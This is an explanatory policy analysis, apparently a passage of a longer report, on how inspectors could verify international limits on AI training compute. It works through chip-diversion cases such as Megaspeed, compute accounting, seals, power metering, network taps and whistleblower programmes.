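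The hardest part of the 2015 Iran deal to apply to AI is basing limits on how much capacity a state would need to cheat. Under that method, negotiators would cap a state's computing power so that it stayed a year away from a prohibited result. For a training run of 10^26 operations, the cap would be about 7,900 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. China has more than 350 times as many H100-equivalents. The threshold of 10^25 operations that Anthropic recommends would lower the cap to about 790. Iran could keep a small enrichment programme under its limits because it bought its reactor fuel from Russia, but a country held to 790 chips would have no AI industry.

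Any ceiling on computing power high enough for a commercial AI business is also high enough for prohibited runs. It can expose chips that a state failed to declare, but not how the declared ones are used. An agreement meant to slow AI might deliberately set the ceiling below commercial demand, but that would raise chip rental prices and make hiding chips more profitable.

The nearest real attempt at national ceilings was a unilateral American rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have allotted most countries roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents in total for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. The bureau said its three-year plan would let the industry know what to expect, but it declined to name amounts for later years, citing changes in national security needs, world politics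 and the AI industry. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, four months after publishing the rule, the bureau announced that it would not enforce it. A negotiated ceiling would need the consent of the countries it limited, so it would probably take longer to agree on and be harder to revise.

Measured against the four conditions, the six baselines compare as follows.

| Baseline | Predictable? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to inflate? | Few false alarms? |
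|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity per dollar of revenue | No | Partly, from company accounts | No | No |
| Similar countries | No | Partly | Yes | No, it flags exporters |
| Own trend | No | Poorly, without a reliable count of chips | No | No |
| Minimum utilization | No | Only with operators' records | No | No |
| Large clusters only | Partly, until methods improve | Better than the rest, since big sites are visible | Partly | Better, though research remains |
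| Negotiated ceiling | Yes, between renegotiations | Only with an accurate count of chips | Yes | Yes, if the count is accurate |

### Chip sales that outran local demand

American officials and journalists have used a version of the mismatch test for several years. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and investigators have since looked for countries and companies that buy more chips than they appear able to use, on the theory that the excess ends up in China.

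In 2024 Singapore became Nvidia's second-largest source of revenue by location, and many observers concluded that traders were re-exporting chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. Nvidia replied that customers use Singapore to centralise invoices and that shipments there were less than 2% of its revenue for fiscal 2025. The company's annual report attributed $23.7 billion of that year's $130.5 billion to Singapore. Two per cent of the total is $2.6 billion, so the billing figure was at least nine times the value of the goods that arrived. An analyst who compared Nvidia's Singapore sales with Singapore's needs would have found a large apparent surplus that mostly reflected invoicing.

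Some smuggling through Singapore was apparently real. The authorities charged three people with fraud in February 2025, as Lim (2025) reported in *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling*. The sales figures had correctly pointed to Singapore, but mostly for the wrong reason. The minister K. Shanmugam said the police inquiry began with an anonymous tip, not a request from another country (Fortune, 2025).

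Malaysia did receive the hardware. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), far more than demand from its own AI companies could explain. Most of that surplus has an innocent explanation, since the country sells computing power to foreigners. But Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in June 2025 the government was checking a report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the models home. If the report was right, counting chips would not have exposed the work, because none were missing. It was uncertain whether such work broke American rules. The November 2026 rule now requires licenses for large-scale cases, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about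 earlier arrangements contestable.

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, because officials see a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The United States in effect treats a country's position in the trade as grounds for scrutiny, without alleging anything about a particular shipment.

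### Megaspeed

The best test of the method is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade. Tom's Hardware reported that American officials noticed these imports did not match the capacity of the data centers the company had disclosed. According to Epoch AI's summary, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. The suspicion was that the missing chips had gone to China.

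| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | It asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| November 2025 | Nvidia says its inventory checks found everything where it should be |
| December 2025 | Nvidia says it has checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware |
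| November 2026 | The United States confirms a criminal investigation and blacklists Megaspeed |

The checks have not settled whether Megaspeed's chips were diverted. Thairath Online reports that Nvidia said its inspections accounted for all the chips and found no diversion, and that Bloomberg, which documented the gap between imports and data centers, found no clear evidence that chips had reached China. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia had also told American officials that its partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had.

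That error is large. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025 for about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. At that price, $4.6 billion buys about 100,000 chips. The company probably owned more, because older models were cheaper, but 50,000 would still be a substantial share of its stock. The November imports came five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements, but that permission does not obviously cover a shipment of that size.

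An undercount in Nvidia's records doesn't prove smuggling. Megaspeed may have stored the uncounted chips, as many cloud companies do while they wait for buildings and power. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the June 2025 inspection in a joint statement but did not disclose its findings or announce charges against the company. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies a week later, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the order does not state that a diversion occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

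The mismatch gave investigators a good reason to look, but more than two years later the public still doesn't know whether the alarm was correct. Investigators also had easier conditions than they would under an AI agreement. They had one company to examine, a supplier with sales records, trade data from several countries and help from the police in Singapore. They were also asking whether the imported chips matched the buildings meant to hold them, which is a much narrower question than how many chips a nation needs.

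Even a successful count is reliable only for the day it is made. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used banned Nvidia chips. The chips were first installed in data centers in other countries, and after the installations passed inspection, the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

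Large-scale diversion happens. The two American departments count 17 defendants in six investigations, accused of smuggling chips worth billions of dollars. That record raises the initial suspicion in cases like Megaspeed's and makes a mismatch more useful as evidence than it would be against a state with no such record. But open records include only a small part of the traffic. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. Megaspeed's imports were worth more than 300 times that. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, so the small total is not evidence that Megaspeed is innocent.

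### Booms as cover and surpluses as a pretext

A government that planned to cheat would benefit from a construction boom. It could let its cloud companies overbuild openly, point to empty data centers elsewhere and describe its own surplus as the same mistake. It would not have to forge loans, contracts or forecasts, because they would be genuine. If inspectors later asked why a large cluster was busy, officials could say that it had found a customer.

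A government that wanted to leave an agreement or justify new sanctions could use the same facts against an innocent rival. It could announce that China had 2.2 million unexplained chips, the gap between Corvino's estimate of need and Zakaria's count, without mentioning Corvino's innocent explanation for the gap.

Both tactics work because officials can choose the measure after they know the result they want. Agreeing on a definition in advance would remove some of that freedom, but a state that expects accusations would still have a reason to exaggerate its needs. Suppose an honest state needs 400,000 chips but declares 600,000, so that a bad year won't put it over its declared number. If every honest state does this, declaring 50% more than needed becomes normal, and a cheating state with the same needs can make the same declaration and hide 200,000 chips.

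## What can inspectors check in place of civilian need?

Under compute accounting, inspectors find the chips, determine which ones have been running, and check whether the declared work accounts for the hours they ran. They don't ask about commercial needs, so a state gains nothing by exaggerating them.

### How compute accounting works

Baker and colleagues set out the method for rules on large-scale AI work. It has four steps.

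1. Owners declare their large clusters and what they used them for. The declared uses include models, data and code, so companies would submit them through systems that let a verifier run agreed tests without copying the contents.
2. Inspectors check that each declared use is accurate and permitted. To check accuracy, they can rerun random pieces of a training run on computers that both sides have secured and see whether the results roughly match. They then test the model against the rules, or compare the size of the run with the limit.
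3. Inspectors check that the declared clusters did nothing else, by comparing the hours the chips worked with the hours the declared uses explain.
4. Inspectors look for clusters that nobody declared. They can follow random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, and rely on intelligence and informants for older ones.

None of these steps requires an estimate of how much computing power a country's customers want. One version of the third step uses this formula:

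explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × achievable share of peak)

Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, which offer 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Meters show that the chips were in use for 5.2 million of those hours and idle for 2 million. The company declares one training run of 7.2 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run accounts for 5 million chip-hours. The other 0.2 million hours of use could supply only about 3% of a run of 10^25 operations, so the company passes. The calculation doesn't use the 2 million idle hours or the number of customers the company had hoped for.

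The weak point is the assumed efficiency. If the company's engineers reached only 30% of peak speed, the same run would take 6.7 million chip-hours. An inspector who assumed 40% would find 1.7 million unexplained hours, enough for about a quarter of a 10^25 run, even though the company had only used its chips inefficiently. Inspectors can't accept a lower figure, because a cheating company could claim to be inefficient and use the spare hours for prohibited work. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the efficiency that good engineers achieve in practice and helping weaker companies to reach it. Work other than AI, such as the weather simulations discussed earlier, needs separate treatment. Owners could move it to ordinary processors or let inspectors examine the code.

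Small errors also add up across a country. If every chip in Zakaria's estimate for China were working, a 1% accounting error would hide about 245 million chip-hours a year, enough for three and a half runs of 10^26 operations. The error grows with the number of working chips, but unplugged and sealed chips add nothing to it, so a data center full of them is easier to check than a busy one.

### More chips, more sites and more warehouses

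Overbuilding doesn't lead to an accusation under this method, but it gives inspectors much more work because they have to count every chip, including those still in crates. If Zitron's estimate of more than $200 billion in warehoused chips is right, there could be over four million of them at the prices Megaspeed paid.

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a state declares *N* stored chips and has secretly removed *m* of them, inspectors need to check about 3*N* ÷ *m* chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 790 H100s for a year. If a state had removed that many, inspectors would need to check about 380 chips from a stock of 100,000, or about 3,800 from a stock of a million. Overbuilding increases the number of checks in proportion to the stock because a cheating state needs the same 790 chips however large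 its stock is.

The number of sites inspectors must monitor depends on the smallest cluster the agreement covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities. Under that rule, all of China's more than 500 AI computing centers would presumably need monitoring, including the half-empty ones.

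Finding undeclared sites is harder than inspecting declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody is hiding them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and has far larger cooling equipment than an ordinary building of its size would need. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. In one test, image-recognition software identified every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

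Inspectors can use sales records to find out who owns most frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They conclude that a state could still hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A construction boom would probably make the search harder, because an empty hall with cooling equipment looks much like a full one from above, and failed operators sell their chips to new owners. Inspectors would do most of this search when the agreement begins, provided that they track every new chip from the factory.

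### How to confirm that chips are idle

Inspectors could start with visits. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, proposes that they count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Visits could begin almost immediately if states agreed to give access. Seals on racks, crates and power switches would then show whether anyone had opened them between visits.

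A power meter for a whole site is much better at confirming that chips are off than that they are on and unused. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, a site with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts at full load. If servers that are on but waiting for work draw 30% as much, a reading of 30 megawatts could mean that all the chips are waiting, or that 30,000 are working and the rest are off. A secret job on 790 of the waiting chips would add about half a megawatt, less than 2% of the reading. If the servers were off and the site drew one megawatt for pumps and lighting, the same job would raise the reading by almost 80%.

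Meters on each server's power supply would give more detailed readings. Baker and colleagues think that counting active chip-hours this way needs little new research, since the industry already bills by the chip-hour. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They could also compare the meter readings with the heat leaving the building.

Hardware records would show more, but they are further from being ready to use. One kind comes from network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a data center's cables. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes taps that send the verifier only a hash of the traffic, while the owner keeps the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data that, in practice, changes if the data is altered. When the verifier picks a hash at random, the owner feeds the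 matching traffic into a sealed computer on site, which checks it and reports the result.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar device, intended for existing sites of around 100,000 chips. The paper leaves physical monitoring of the cluster to others. Little traffic on a cable is also weak evidence on its own that the chips are idle, because chips inside the monitored group can work for some time without sending much data out.

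Chips could also sign records of their own work. These records would give inspectors the clearest view of how the chips are used, but Baker and colleagues warn that determined states could probably defeat the security features of existing chips. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features, and fixing flaws in the hardware itself could require replacing millions of chips.

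| Method | What it shows about spare chips | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, seals and cameras | The chips are there, unplugged and untouched | Almost immediate | Needs access to every site |
| Power meters | The chips are off | Little research, but many meters to install | Hidden cables and generators |
| Network taps | No declared or undeclared data went in or out | Designs and parts exist, but need testing against attack | Can miss work inside the monitored group |
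| Records from the chips | What each chip computed | Probably years | Existing chips are not secure enough |

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The system described in the 2026 overview was still at the paper stage, with experts invited to look for faults. A state that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely on the methods in the first two rows, which are also best suited to chips that are switched off.

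### Rules for spare chips

Occasional visits would not stop a state from using spare chips for prohibited work. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 operations in three days, so an inspector who visited once a month could find it idle every time. An agreement would therefore need rules for idle capacity, such as requiring owners to declare it, switch it off and keep it under seal.

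Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires owners to power off any hardware whose activity inspectors can't verify, and requires inspectors to keep checking that it stays off. The draft cites the IAEA's use of seals as a precedent. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the most reliable fallback, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point.

A broken seal warns other states but doesn't slow the owner down. A government that had decided to leave the agreement could break the seals and finish its training run within days. Storing the network equipment elsewhere would delay the government for longer, because chips can't train a large model together without fast connections.

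Scher and Thiergart suggest a milder version that would let the owner keep serving customers. Chips would be split into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough to answer users' requests, but not for the groups to train a model together efficiently. A single group of 128 H100s would need about six years for a training run of 10^25 operations, but only about seven months for one of 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty, so the method works better with a higher limit.

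### What the rules would cost honest owners

These rules would add inspectors and paperwork for a company that is already losing money because it built too much. The direct cost of a seal could be modest. If inspectors took three days to release 100,000 chips for a new customer, the owner would lose about $14 million in rent at $2 an hour per chip, on chips worth about $3 billion. Monitoring working chips would cost more. The target in the system overview is to keep the cost of monitoring equipment below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For this cluster, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million.

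Owners would also lose flexibility, because a company that wanted to give sealed chips to its own researchers would first have to request the chips' release and declare the experiments. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information, but argue that the danger from superintelligent AI justifies both.

The most sensitive fact about an overbuilt data center may be that it is empty, because lenders who found out might demand their money back and customers might demand lower prices. Baker and colleagues propose several protections that would help keep this private. Inspectors could read the meters on site with the owner's staff present, and owners could take apart a random sample of the meters to check for spying equipment. The verifier could receive only a yes or no on whether the hours add up.

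These protections are more convincing for idle chips than for busy ones. A switched-off server has no workload to reveal, while detailed power readings from a working cluster may show what kind of job it is running. A rival would still learn where the data centers are and could target them militarily. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

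### A region with 100,000 idle chips

Inspectors can still use a surplus to decide where to begin asking questions, since a state could turn the largest groups of spare chips to prohibited work fastest. Suppose a region declares 250,000 H100s and says 100,000 have no customers. Of those, 60,000 are in racks at a new campus and 40,000 are in a warehouse.

| Question | Answer that would ease the concern | Answer that would sharpen it |
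|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Serial numbers match the sales records | Several thousand serial numbers are missing |
| Have they been working? | Power use has been close to zero since installation | The campus drew 40 megawatts for two weeks in May |
| Could they train a model together? | Nobody has installed the fast network | The network is complete and tested |
| Why are there no customers? | Tenders and loan papers show a plan that failed | The owner turned customers away during a shortage |
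| Who has worked there? | Guards and electricians describe a quiet site | The staff list includes engineers who train large models |

The first two answers can settle whether anyone used these chips for prohibited work. The fourth can't, because a government using a boom as cover would also have genuine tenders and loans. Forty megawatts for two weeks would be a serious finding, since that could power nearly two runs of 10^25 operations.

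Most findings would be less clear. Suppose the switched-off campus should draw one megawatt and the meter shows 2.5. The extra power could be running about 1,500 chips, or pumps. Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, each more costly than the last.

The verifier would first request clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in past arms control agreements. For example, the operator might explain that the cooling pumps run all winter to keep the pipes from freezing. Inspectors could test this by stopping the pumps for an hour and watching the meter.

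If the reading hardly moved, inspectors could open a focused investigation, in which they would trace the cables, check more racks and recount the chips. The IAEA also responds to some unclear findings by recounting a facility's nuclear material. Such recounts are slow and expensive, so owners have a reason to keep good records. The next step is more intrusive verification, in which inspectors see information that the agreement normally protects, such as detailed test results or even the code.

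The verifier could also demand a precautionary pause, in which the owner turns off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A pause would cost the owner of an idle campus almost nothing, but it would be very expensive if it covered the region's 150,000 working chips. Finally, to deter a state from committing many small violations, each with a plausible excuse, the other states could apply a partial penalty, either at reduced strength or with some probability.

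Both sides would need to agree on this procedure before the first dispute. The system overview warns that a state could blame every violation on a faulty sensor if the verifier always accepted that excuse. If the verifier treated every fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and small clusters

People who have worked at a site may know about activity that the meters missed. Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could set up both without new technology. Scher cites the SEC, the American financial regulator, as a model. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

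Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project at a supposedly idle campus would also involve electricians, security guards and suppliers, who could notice heat and deliveries even if they didn't understand AI.

A government might watch its employees too closely for them to report anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant staff make regular visits of equal length to an office the verifier controls, so that the government can't tell who spoke. Inspectors could interview them there and ask whether the site's declarations match what they have seen. Interviews might fail against a small, loyal team, and if AI systems take over more of the research, there will be fewer people to interview. Scher also lists searches at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention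 lets its members request such inspections at any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

Even used together, these methods would miss some research. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100s, so a small group could keep doing banned research in an ordinary office.

Such a group would still need more chips for full-scale tests. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods that might have come from secret research. This review would miss a group that had its own large hidden data center. A small secret project could also run a large test on a spare cluster, but seals would make that harder to do unnoticed.
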